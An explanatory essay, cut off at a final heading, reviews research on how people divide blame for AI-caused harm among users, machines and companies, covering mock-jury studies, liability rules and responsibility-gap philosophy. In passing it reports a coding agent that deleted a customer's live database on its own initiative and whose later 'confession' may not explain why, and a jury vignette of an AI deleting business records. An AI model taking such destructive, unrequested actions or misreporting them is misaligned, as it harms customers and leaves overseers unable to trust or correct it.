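Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) asked people about a car that kills a pedestrian while a human and a machine share control. In some cases the human drives and the machine monitors, ready to intervene, and in others the roles are reversed.

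In some stories only one of the two makes a mistake. The main driver is on a safe course until the monitor swerves into the pedestrian. People blamed whichever one had made the mistake, by a margin of roughly 60 points out of 100 in the first two experiments, and it hardly mattered whether that was the human or the machine. (These ratings combine blame with causal responsibility.)

In other stories, both make a mistake. The main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the monitor does nothing, much as in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, when neither the car nor its backup driver braked in time. People blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. They also blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human than with another machine. In the first experiment, a machine's blame score was 68 when it shared control with another machine, 57 when it drove with a human monitor, and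 53 when it monitored a human driver.

Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when both the driver and the car fail, but their later experiments give less reason to worry. When they rewrote the stories as realistic newspaper articles, the gap in blame between human and machine fell to 11 points among 375 participants. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read the same kind of articles, the gap was only 2.6 points. Of 40 demographic groups, 33 blamed the human more, but evidence about a particular crash could easily outweigh such a small difference.

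*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger gap. The 250 participants read about a car that drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes. In the researchers' model, participants held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver.

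The driver was paying attention in one version and was looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming in the others. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not think this made the driver less responsible. They held a daydreaming driver about as responsible as one reading the news.

This is hard to explain with the Path Model, in which a lower capacity to prevent harm should reduce blame. One possible explanation is that people blame the driver for becoming distracted. Beckers and colleagues' participants may have thought that anyone who uses such a car should stay alert, and that distraction is no excuse. That standard is harsh, since research on attention shows that people are bad at supervising a machine for long periods. Blame for distraction also doesn't explain why participants assigned most of the responsibility even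 to the attentive driver.

People can judge an automated car more harshly than a human driver when the car has no human to share the blame. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), separate groups judged a human driver and an automated car that made the same mistakes. In two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed the automated car more.

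Participants also assigned less blame for mistakes in harder situations. In the second experiment, average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants still blamed the machine more than the human in unfamiliar situations, which are especially hard for machines. Franklin and colleagues had expected people to make allowances for this difficulty.

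It isn't clear why people judged the machine more harshly than the human here, when they judged it less harshly in every part of the bank hack. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard of driving. Unmet expectations of perfect driving are an unlikely reason, because participants thought the automated car was more likely than the human to make a mistake. Participants could also blame only the driver, whether human or automated, so anyone who wanted to blame the manufacturer may have expressed it through the car's rating. The bank hack is also a deliberate crime, while the crashes are mistakes, and people may doubt that software can have a guilty intention but readily believe that it drove badly.

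Meier and colleagues ran three experiments with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In these stories, a human and a machine act independently, and neither supervises the other. Participants again put more blame on whichever one broke a norm. In the third experiment, blaming one more also meant blaming the other less, and this effect was equally strong in both directions. The results suggest that the preference for blaming humans may depend on whether they are in charge of the machine, and not only on the fact that they are human.

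### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

An AI's output can also become evidence against the professional who uses it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist misses an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient dies because treatment is delayed.

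In the brain-bleed case, participants were most likely to side with the patient when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had missed it. Nearly 75% did so, compared with just over 56% when AI was not mentioned and 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed.

This study shows how an AI's answer changes what people expect of its user, but it doesn't directly test how people divide blame, because participants did not decide whether the AI was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues told their own mock jurors that a duty to prevent harm could come from a person's role, a promise or a prior warning. A radiologist's role already creates a duty, and an AI that flags a bleed adds a warning. The AI's correct answer also suggests that the bleed was visible, which weakens the defence that nobody could have seen it.

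Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced support for the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right until someone tells them otherwise. Jurors seem to have taken the shared miss as a sign that the case was hard, which is a little surprising because they might have thought the radiologist careless for trusting an AI with a known error rate.

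The radiologist's working method also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a malpractice case in which the researchers varied what the radiologist did. The hypothetical case was the same as in the earlier research, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that jurors sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read the images once rather than twice. He noted that a second reading takes more time, so hospitals would have to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

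The double reading lowered blame even though the radiologist still missed the problem. Jurors may have given credit for the extra effort, or seen the radiologist as exercising independent judgment. If the second explanation is right, acting independently of an AI does not always attract the extra blame that a simple version of the autonomy theory would predict, because people can also see independence as a sign of care.

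### Blaming an AI for one's own mistakes

Most of these participants judged someone else, but people who have caused harm themselves have a motive to blame the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Dong and Bocian's (2024) research on blaming AI for one's own wrongs as evidence that people judge themselves and others differently when AI is involved.

The last loan experiment tested this directly by having some people imagine themselves as the employee and others judge an employee called Jo. With an AI teammate, the average score was 64 for Jo and 56 for people judging themselves. With a human teammate, the scores were 55 and 45. People judged themselves less harshly than others judged Jo, by 8 points with an AI teammate and 10 with a human one.

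Figures from Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that this self-serving tendency and the effect of having an AI teammate are about the same size and add together, although they write that the AI effect overrides the tendency. A participant who imagined working with an AI accepted roughly as much responsibility as observers gave Jo for working with a colleague. Working with an AI made people accept more responsibility, but they were still lenient with themselves.

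These participants also faced no penalty for accepting responsibility. A real loan officer might lose a job or a licence, and so would have much more reason to blame the software. The mushroom experiments by Mara and colleagues had the same limitation. An experiment in which participants actually made a harmful mistake with an AI's help, and stood to lose money for it, would provide better evidence.

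### What moves blame toward the user or the AI

The most consistent finding is that people base blame on who made the bad choice. If they know the AI made it, they often blame the AI more than the user. If they don't know, or if both were at fault, they tend to blame the user more, although this tendency was very small in the national driving sample.

People could therefore blame different parties for the PocketOS deletion, depending on what they had heard. Someone who read that the agent acted on its own initiative has a reason to blame the agent. A car-rental customer who heard only that PocketOS had lost the bookings while using an AI tool would probably blame PocketOS.

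| What varies | Moves blame toward the user | Moves blame toward the AI | How good the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the harmful act | The user ordered it | The AI chose it after an innocent request | Large effects, but all from one story about a bank |
| Who broke a norm | Only the user made a mistake | Only the AI made a mistake | Strong, with similar results in driving, medicine and military stories |
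| Whether the case is ambiguous | Nobody knows which of them was at fault | Readers learn that the AI acted on its own | Consistent for loan teams, but nobody has varied the ambiguity alone |
| Who is judging | An observer judges another person | Users judge themselves | Moderate, from people who only imagined being at fault |
| How researchers measure blame | One slider makes people who won't blame software blame the user | Separate scales let people blame the AI without sparing the user | Plausible, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same story |

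## Does blaming the AI take blame off the company?

Blaming an AI system can take some blame off the company behind it, but the effect is usually small and depends a lot on how researchers ask the question. The reduction is clearest when people have to divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties. When they rate each party separately, they mostly still blame the company.

The worry that companies will scapegoat AI comes partly from real cases. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center selected only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians for early COVID-19 vaccine doses, while also selecting some administrators and remote workers. Its leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) starts from this case and asks whether people who see an AI as having a mind blame the humans less.

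### Human-like AI and the company's share

In Joo's first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among four parties, giving the programmer 40% on average, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. They also rated how much of a mind the AI seemed to have on a seven-point scale. For each extra point on that scale, the AI's share of responsibility was about 4 percentage points higher and the company's about 3 percentage points lower.

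That is only a correlation, so Joo then gave some of the AIs personal details such as a name and a hobby. The 163 participants in the second study and the 101 in the third read about either a human-like AI or a plain one. In the third study, the human-like AI could also make intentional decisions. Participants rated blame on separate seven-point scales in the second study and divided 100% of the blame in the third.

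| Party | Second study, plain AI | Second study, human-like AI | Third study, plain AI | Third study, human-like AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6% | 10% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29% | 23% |
| Company's AI management team | – | – | 31% | 30% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11% | 11% |

When people rated each party's blame on a separate scale, the company's rating was slightly higher if the AI was human-like, though that difference could be chance. When people divided a fixed total of blame among the parties, a human-like AI reduced the company's share by 6 points.

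Some of that fall is arithmetic, because the AI's extra 4 points had to come from the other parties. But if the other parties' shares had all shrunk in proportion, the company would have lost less than 2 points, so people may also have judged it more leniently. The evidence for this is weak, because Joo used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction, and the company's result was barely significant (p = 0.045). A standard two-sided test would have given about 0.09. The share of blame given to the company's own AI team also hardly changed.

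In a press release published by Scimex, Joo says that seeing AI as human-like reduces blame on "human stakeholders". That claim is broader than these results support, since participants did not blame the programmer or the government any less. Other experiments also suggest that companies cannot easily shift blame to their software. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's participants blamed the developers more than the robot even when the robot killed someone on purpose, and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a negligent developer more than the AI that chose to hack a bank.

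### Weaker outrage at algorithms

Companies might also benefit if people are less angry when software does something wrong. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, most of them about a tech company that hired almost no women because the screener of its job applications had marked women down. The screener was an algorithm for some participants and a human-resources specialist for others.

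In the main comparison, with 770 people, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the specialist did. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the gap. The researchers found the same pattern in a British sample of about 1,500 people and among Norwegian tech workers. In Norway the gap was largest among workers who said they knew a lot about AI, so it doesn't seem to come from ignorance about AI.

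Being less outraged at an act isn't the same as blaming the company less, however. When Bigman and colleagues asked about the company directly, they measured outrage twice:

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Algorithm screens | Specialist screens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before participants learned of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| After they learned of it | 65 | 60 |
| Increase | 41 | 49 |

The researchers emphasise that outrage rose less when the algorithm discriminated. But a company worried about its reputation would care more about the final level of outrage, and using an algorithm did not lower that. People already disliked the use of an algorithm for hiring, which roughly cancelled any later leniency.

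Two of the other studies found that using an algorithm gave the company some protection. In one, people compared two companies that had discriminated, and judged the one that used an algorithm about 5 points less harshly on a scale that combined blame, punishment and anger. In the other, 225 men considered a case in which rejected applicants sued a company. Their agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 if an algorithm had screened the applicants and 67 if a specialist had.

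That 18-point gap is the largest benefit to a company in this research, but the lawsuit was for intentional discrimination. Someone who doubts that software can be prejudiced would have a good legal reason to side with the company. The result may not apply to negligence claims, which don't require proof of a motive.

Bigman and colleagues also made the algorithm seem more human by telling some participants that it had developed its own tastes and opinions. Those participants saw more prejudice in it but were no more or less outraged. The reputation of the algorithm's makers had more effect on outrage. When the programmers worked for a firm known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.8 out of 7, the same as for a human who discriminated. When they worked for an egalitarian firm, it averaged 5.0.

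### Delegating to a machine

Participants in these studies only gave opinions. In some economic experiments, other participants could take money away from someone, which better tests whether a person who hands a task to a machine escapes punishment. A company that lets an AI make a decision is in a similar position, although the decision-makers in these experiments were all individuals.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran their experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved ten puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was a person in one group and an algorithm in the other. The algorithm made as many mistakes as people did. The participant whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

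People were fairly generous even after failures. In the algorithm group, they gave choosers an average of €0.85 when the chooser's own answer failed and €1.30 when the algorithm's answer failed. In the human-delegate group, they gave an average of €0.73 when the chooser's own answer failed and €0.83 when the delegate's answer failed. Only the difference in the algorithm group was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment.

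This evidence is weaker than it looks. It shows that a machine protects people better than a human delegate only if the 44-cent benefit is reliably larger than the 10-cent one, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap could easily be due to chance. The small benefit from human delegates is also a little surprising, because earlier research described in *Blame the Machine?*, an article on personnel decisions, found that people often blame whoever carries out a decision instead of whoever made it.

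Two later experiments found no extra leniency for people who used a machine. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could pay to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. They were more lenient toward people who had followed selfish advice than toward those who had received no advice, but it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. They also held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, much as Nyilasy and colleagues' participants held an employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI.

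In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) studied people who told an AI or human agent how far to put profit above accuracy, at a possible cost to a charity. Another 300 people could pay to report these instructions and give the charity the profit. This second group reported unethical instructions equally often for AI and human agents.

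People behave worse when they can delegate to AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that 95% of people were honest when they did a task themselves, but only 12% to 16% were under one form of AI delegation. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, about 35% of people who had to share $10 with a stranger used ChatGPT, although it took longer. They gave significantly less than the others, though stingier people may have been more inclined to use it. Together with the punishment results, this suggests that using AI may ease wrongdoers' consciences more than it persuades others that they are less to blame.

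### What mock jurors do when they can't blame the AI

American juries can't assign fault to an AI system. A juror who privately blames the software must either shift that blame to someone else or divide it among several parties, and no one can tell from the verdict which they did. Nguyen and colleagues tried to observe how people reassign this blame. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each of them two of four stories. In every story the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the user and the company that built and deployed the AI.

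| Story | What happens | Deployer's part in the harm | Judgments that gave the AI some fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake kidnapping | A scammer uses a fan's fake recordings of an influencer to extort money from her husband | None shown, since other software may have made the recording | 16% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet and his friend's advice to fast | None, since the fasting did the damage | 10% |
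| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduces it for strangers | It trained the AI on the upload without asking for explicit consent | 40% |
| Data loss | An AI told to fix a restaurant's slow website deletes a neighbour's business records | Its AI could delete files without asking | 37% |

In the first round, jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, deployer, user and AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three. Of the 190 jurors with usable answers to both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. Many of them did so in only one, so the AI received some fault in 25% of all judgments.

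Some of these jurors let the AI's blame replace the company's. The juror who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data said the company deserved no separate blame because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Others saw the AI as an extension of the company. One gave the AI 35% for the same deletion but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. After the AI was removed from the list, another juror gave its share of the blame to the company, reasoning that "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

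### Two ways to measure blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean blame that moves from the AI to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Identifying leakage requires a standard for where the blame should have gone, and they offer two.

Let V₁, D₁, U₁ and A₁ be the first-round shares of the victim, deployer, user and AI, and V₂, D₂ and U₂ the second-round shares. The first benchmark gives the AI's whole share to the deployer and leaves the victim and user as they were. Any net increase for those two is absolute leakage:

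absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁)

The second benchmark keeps the three remaining parties in the same proportions and scales them up until they total 100%. A party with a first-round share of V₁ should then end up with 100 × V₁ ÷ (100 − A₁). Proportional leakage is whatever the victim and user receive beyond that:

proportional leakage = (V₂ − 100 × V₁ ÷ (100 − A₁)) + (U₂ − 100 × U₁ ÷ (100 − A₁))

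In the first round, three jurors divided the blame for the leaked manuscript identically: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their answers then diverged.

| Second-round answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
| All shares grow in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
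| The third juror's answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

The negative figure means the deployer took more than its proportional share. In the last row, the deployer's share fell from 40% to 30% once the AI was removed. This juror moved those 10 points, and the 15 the AI had held, to the victim and user.

Among the judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 of 97 (73%) showed absolute leakage: 31 to the user alone, 23 to the victim alone and 17 to both. Proportional leakage was much rarer, at 26 of 95 (27%), excluding two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, for which the formula doesn't work. So in about 45 of the 71 judgments, the user and victim gained no more fault than rescaling would have given them.

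The benchmarks reflect different views of what an AI system is. If it resembles an employee or a product, the deployer should answer for everything it does, and the 73% figure is the relevant one. American courts add an employee's fault to the employer's. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. If the AI is more like a bankrupt wrongdoer, the proportional benchmark fits better, because American law usually divides that person's share among the others in proportion to their fault.

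The absolute benchmark counts the second juror in the table as having leaked 8 points, even though that juror's view of how the company, user and victim compare did not change. The 27% figure is therefore a better measure of whether people blame the company less because they first blamed the AI. Among all judgments, including those that never blamed the AI, absolute leakage occurred in about 18% and proportional leakage in about 7%.

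Even these figures may include some blame that jurors had not first placed on the AI. People sometimes change their minds when they answer a question twice, and no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. The researchers reminded jurors of their earlier answers, so forgetting is an unlikely cause, but a juror might have reconsidered the victim's carelessness. A full account would also subtract the jurors who gave the deployer more than its proportional share.

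Another problem is that about 25 of the 97 AI-blaming judgments come from the two stories in which the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. A juror who refuses to move the AI's fault onto an innocent company is treating it fairly, but the absolute measure counts this as leakage. The proportional measure handles these cases better, since a company that starts with no fault has none to lose. Even if all 25 judgments leaked in the absolute sense, at least 46 of the other 72 (64%) did too, so the two stories alone don't explain the main result.

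### What leakage costs the victim

How much a leak matters depends on the rules that turn fault into money. Some of these rules govern what happens when the victim is partly at fault:

- Comparative negligence reduces the compensation by the victim's share of fault.
- Modified comparative negligence does the same, but gives the victim nothing at 50% fault or more. (Some states set the bar at 51%.)
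- Contributory negligence gives the victim nothing at even 1% fault.

Other rules decide who pays when there is more than one defendant:

- Several liability, also called proportionate liability, makes each defendant pay only for its own share.
- Joint and several liability lets the victim collect everything owed from any defendant with at least 1% of the fault.
- A modified version allows this only against a defendant with at least 51%.

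Suppose the user in the manuscript case has no money, so the victim can collect only from the deployer. The table applies the rules to the same three second-round answers and the $100,000 loss. The first three rows assume comparative negligence.

| Rule | Deployer absorbs the AI's share [10, 55, 35] | Shares grow in proportion [12, 47, 41] | The third juror's answer [25, 30, 45] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
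| Several liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% fault | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the user could pay, the victim would receive $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 under comparative negligence, whichever rule applied to the defendants. Blame that shifts to the victim always hurts the victim, but blame that shifts to the user does so mainly when the user is poor. This also explains why a company in court has more reason to blame the user, as Tesla did with George McGee, than to blame software that can't pay.

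Under the 51% rule, a small shift of blame away from the deployer can greatly reduce what the victim collects. The first two jurors differ by only 8 points on the deployer's fault, but the victim collects $90,000 in one case and $47,000 in the other. A threshold also mattered for the Pennsylvania employer. Its own 45% share was below that state's 60% threshold, but adding the employee's 19% made it liable for the whole amount.

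### Do jurors adjust their findings to reach a threshold?

Sharp thresholds give jurors a reason to adjust how much fault they assign. Under the modified rule, a juror who feels sorry for a victim at 50% fault could write down 49% instead, and the victim would receive $51,000 rather than nothing. In the third round, Nguyen and colleagues taught about two-thirds of the jurors one rule with a threshold and taught the rest only rules without one. An on-screen calculator showed the dollar result of each allocation.

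Among jurors who had learned about a threshold, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, whose jurors didn't know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 did. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. With all four rules combined, knowing the rule made a result in the victim's favour about 4 percentage points more likely (margin of error 0.3 to 7.6).

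The individual cases look more suspicious than the averages. One juror repeated an earlier explanation for assigning 50% of the blame to the victim of the data loss, but made "a small adjustment" to 49%. Another raised the deployer's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, although this wasn't in the story. None of the jurors who explained why they crossed a threshold mentioned the money.

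The experiment can't rule out a larger effect. For the 51% rule, the estimate was 7 points, but the margin of error runs up to 15. Many jurors were also far from the threshold when they learned about it. In the contributory negligence group, only 23% of the judgments had put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, where a sympathetic juror could most plausibly reduce it to zero. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue (2012), who found that real juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% fault in states where doing so would end the claim. That finding fits the nine judgments that moved in the victim's favour, though a comparison between states doesn't prove that the rule caused the difference.

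### The proposed reform

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care and so contributes to an accidental harm. A victim could then collect full damages from a careless company even if jurors had shifted the AI's blame to a user with no money. Nevada and Oregon, which otherwise limit each defendant to its own share, already make a similar exception for toxic spills. The researchers accept that the change could slow smaller AI companies, but think stronger incentives for safety are worth it.

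One objection is that jurors might assign a little fault to an innocent company so that it has to pay for everyone. The experiment provides some evidence against this. Jurors cleared the deployer in 58 judgments before learning about joint and several liability, and in only two of those did they then assign it any fault (10% each time). But one of those two changes would have made the company owe $90,000, and the juror didn't explain it. Real trials could also turn out differently, because these jurors read a paragraph and decided alone, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to challenge a percentage chosen to make the company pay.

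The reform would do nothing for the 23 judgments in which blame shifted only to the victim. It also wouldn't help if a juror blamed the AI so completely that the company had no fault, because joint and several liability requires the company to be at least 1% at fault. A more direct remedy might be to tell jurors that the AI's actions count as the deployer's own, just as the law already treats employees' actions as their employer's. Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors only that the AI could not be at fault, so they didn't test whether telling them its actions were the deployer's would stop blame from shifting.

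## Does AI leave harms for which no one is responsible?

In nearly all the experiments so far, participants blamed someone. Some philosophers think that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves blame, which they call a responsibility gap. If they are right, people who blame the user or the company in such cases are mistaken.

### The argument for a gap

The argument has four premises:

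1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who build and use a learning machine sometimes lack that control and foresight.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. There is nobody else who could be.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, defended the first two, starting with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn from written or implicit instructions how a thing will behave, which gives them control over it.

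No manual can fully predict how a machine that rewrites its own rules will behave. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers the terrain it has crossed, uses those memories to judge new ground, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on experience the rover gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted this wait.

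Matthias thought programmers were gradually losing control. They can read a conventional program line by line, but they can't read what a neural network has learned and can only test how it behaves. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use also has to make mistakes to improve, so its maker can't remove them all in advance. He thought giving up such machines was unrealistic.

His hardest cases are machines that keep learning after delivery. A model like the one inside PocketOS's coding agent does most of its learning before release, so the developer can test the version that customers will use. But tests cover only the situations that testers anticipate, and they may not have anticipated that an agent would delete a customer's live database to fix a credential problem.

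Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took up a question Matthias had set aside, whether the machine itself could be responsible. His example is an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army of the danger or could not have predicted the decision, just as parents aren't responsible for what their grown children do. The commanding officer isn't responsible either if the machine really chose its own target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to pity. Sparrow argues that such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

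Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to answer for what they do. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. That conclusion is specific to war, since a lift manufacturer, for example, has no comparable duty to ensure that someone is to blame for every delay.

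### What kind of responsibility is missing?

A victim may want compensation, an explanation or punishment, and AI doesn't threaten all of these equally. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that compensation is easier than punishment, because the law can make companies pay whether or not they were at fault, or set up an insurance fund. He cites evidence that every known society punishes wrongdoers, and that people try to match the punishment to what the wrongdoer deserves. As robots cause more harm, he expects people to look for someone to punish and sometimes find nobody who deserves it. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

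Danaher holds that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so an ordinary careless mistake is not enough. A company could therefore deserve some blame and owe a great deal of money while nobody in it deserved to go to prison. Large development teams make this more likely, because each member's share of the blame may be small.

He thinks the gap may lead people to punish scapegoats, or to lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves. The public may also become more willing to listen to opponents of retributive punishment. He warns that manufacturers could make robots more human-like so that the robots attract the blame. Joo's experiments, described earlier, suggest that this would help a company only a little.

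Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem further:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision | A doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis |
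| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A private contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | An engineer considers only the technical benefits of an AI system |

Matthias described only the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this gap is older than AI, because large organisations have long spread decisions over so many people that nobody is clearly at fault. The other gaps matter because closing one can leave the rest open. If Cursor or Railway had paid the car-rental firms for their lost bookings, the firms would still not know why the agent deleted anything, since its "confession" may not describe what led to the command.

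### Did the makers and users accept the risk?

The most direct reply to the premise about foresight is that people can be responsible for a harm without having foreseen exactly how it would happen. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child might step into the road, but knows that one might. Similarly, a company that sells an agent able to delete files knows that the agent may delete the wrong ones.

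Matthias considered a similar argument and rejected it. He wrote that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not answer the question of responsibility. This is the weakest step in his argument, because drivers and surgeons also have only statistical knowledge of the harm they may do, and people still expect them to act on it. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it failed to advertise their dangers properly.

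Sparrow's answer is better. He agrees that an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. But he argues that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its target, so the officer would be answering for a decision the weapon made. This argument is more convincing the more the machine's "choice" resembles a person's. Sparrow thought the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery.

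The reply works well against careless companies, especially those that ignored earlier reports of trouble, but less well against companies that tested their products thoroughly, warned their customers and were unlucky. Danaher thinks it would be unfair to treat the release of any autonomous machine as gross negligence, because people don't treat the makers of other useful but risky devices that way. The remaining gap is narrower than the one Matthias described, and is limited to harms that happen despite reasonable care.

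### Can a company be responsible when no individual is?

Matthias and Sparrow mostly consider individual people and the machine. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adds the company. His example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company. But the courts looked for individuals to blame for an organisational failure, and they held no one responsible to a degree that matched the disaster.

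List holds that anything can be responsible if it can judge right and wrong, get the information it needs and control its choices. A well-run company can do all three with the help of its compliance department or ethics committee. Unlike a hurricane or a dog, it can also answer when people challenge its reasons. List (2019) uses this view in *Group Responsibility* to support civil and even criminal liability for companies.

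This reply fits how most people think, since participants in many of the experiments blamed developers or companies heavily. Matthias seems to have moved towards this view too. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

But List doesn't think holding companies responsible closes the gap completely. He doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer, but accepts that an AI might cause harm even if everyone involved, including the company, took proper care. He would therefore allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system itself, or someone legally representing it, could bear responsibility. Where that is unrealistic, he suggests making owners or operators pay regardless of fault.

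Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that a "moral" AI is too much to require of current technology. He also argues that responsibility can be transferred to a company only because people already have good reasons to hold groups responsible, so AI needs no special rule. If he is right, the ferry case and the chatbot case raise much the same problem.

Companies may also fail to satisfy people's wish to punish, since a company can't be imprisoned. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were unhappy with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer.

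### Can people take responsibility for what they didn't control?

Another reply is to reject the control premise. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think badly of the driver if he said the death was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. David Enoch and Maximilian Kiener have argued that such a person can make himself responsible by declaring that he is, and Enoch thinks the driver ought to. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener describes how he applied the idea to autonomous weapons. On his account, someone in a suitable position could take responsibility for what the weapon does.

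People could also do this in advance. Under what Danaher calls command responsibility, the senior managers of a company that releases robots would answer for whatever the robots do, as officers answer for their troops. Managers who knew the rule beforehand could hardly complain that it was unfair, and they would have a reason to build in safeguards. But Danaher also warns of a precedent that many people think was unjust. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

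The strongest objection, Kiener reports, is that nobody can create responsibility simply by announcing it. In practice, the people with the most to lose are also unlikely to volunteer to take responsibility, as Tesla's insistence that George McGee alone was to blame for the Florida crash suggests. If the law forces managers to accept responsibility, that can hardly be called their own declaration, and Danaher's worry about fairness applies again.

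### Is the gap overstated?

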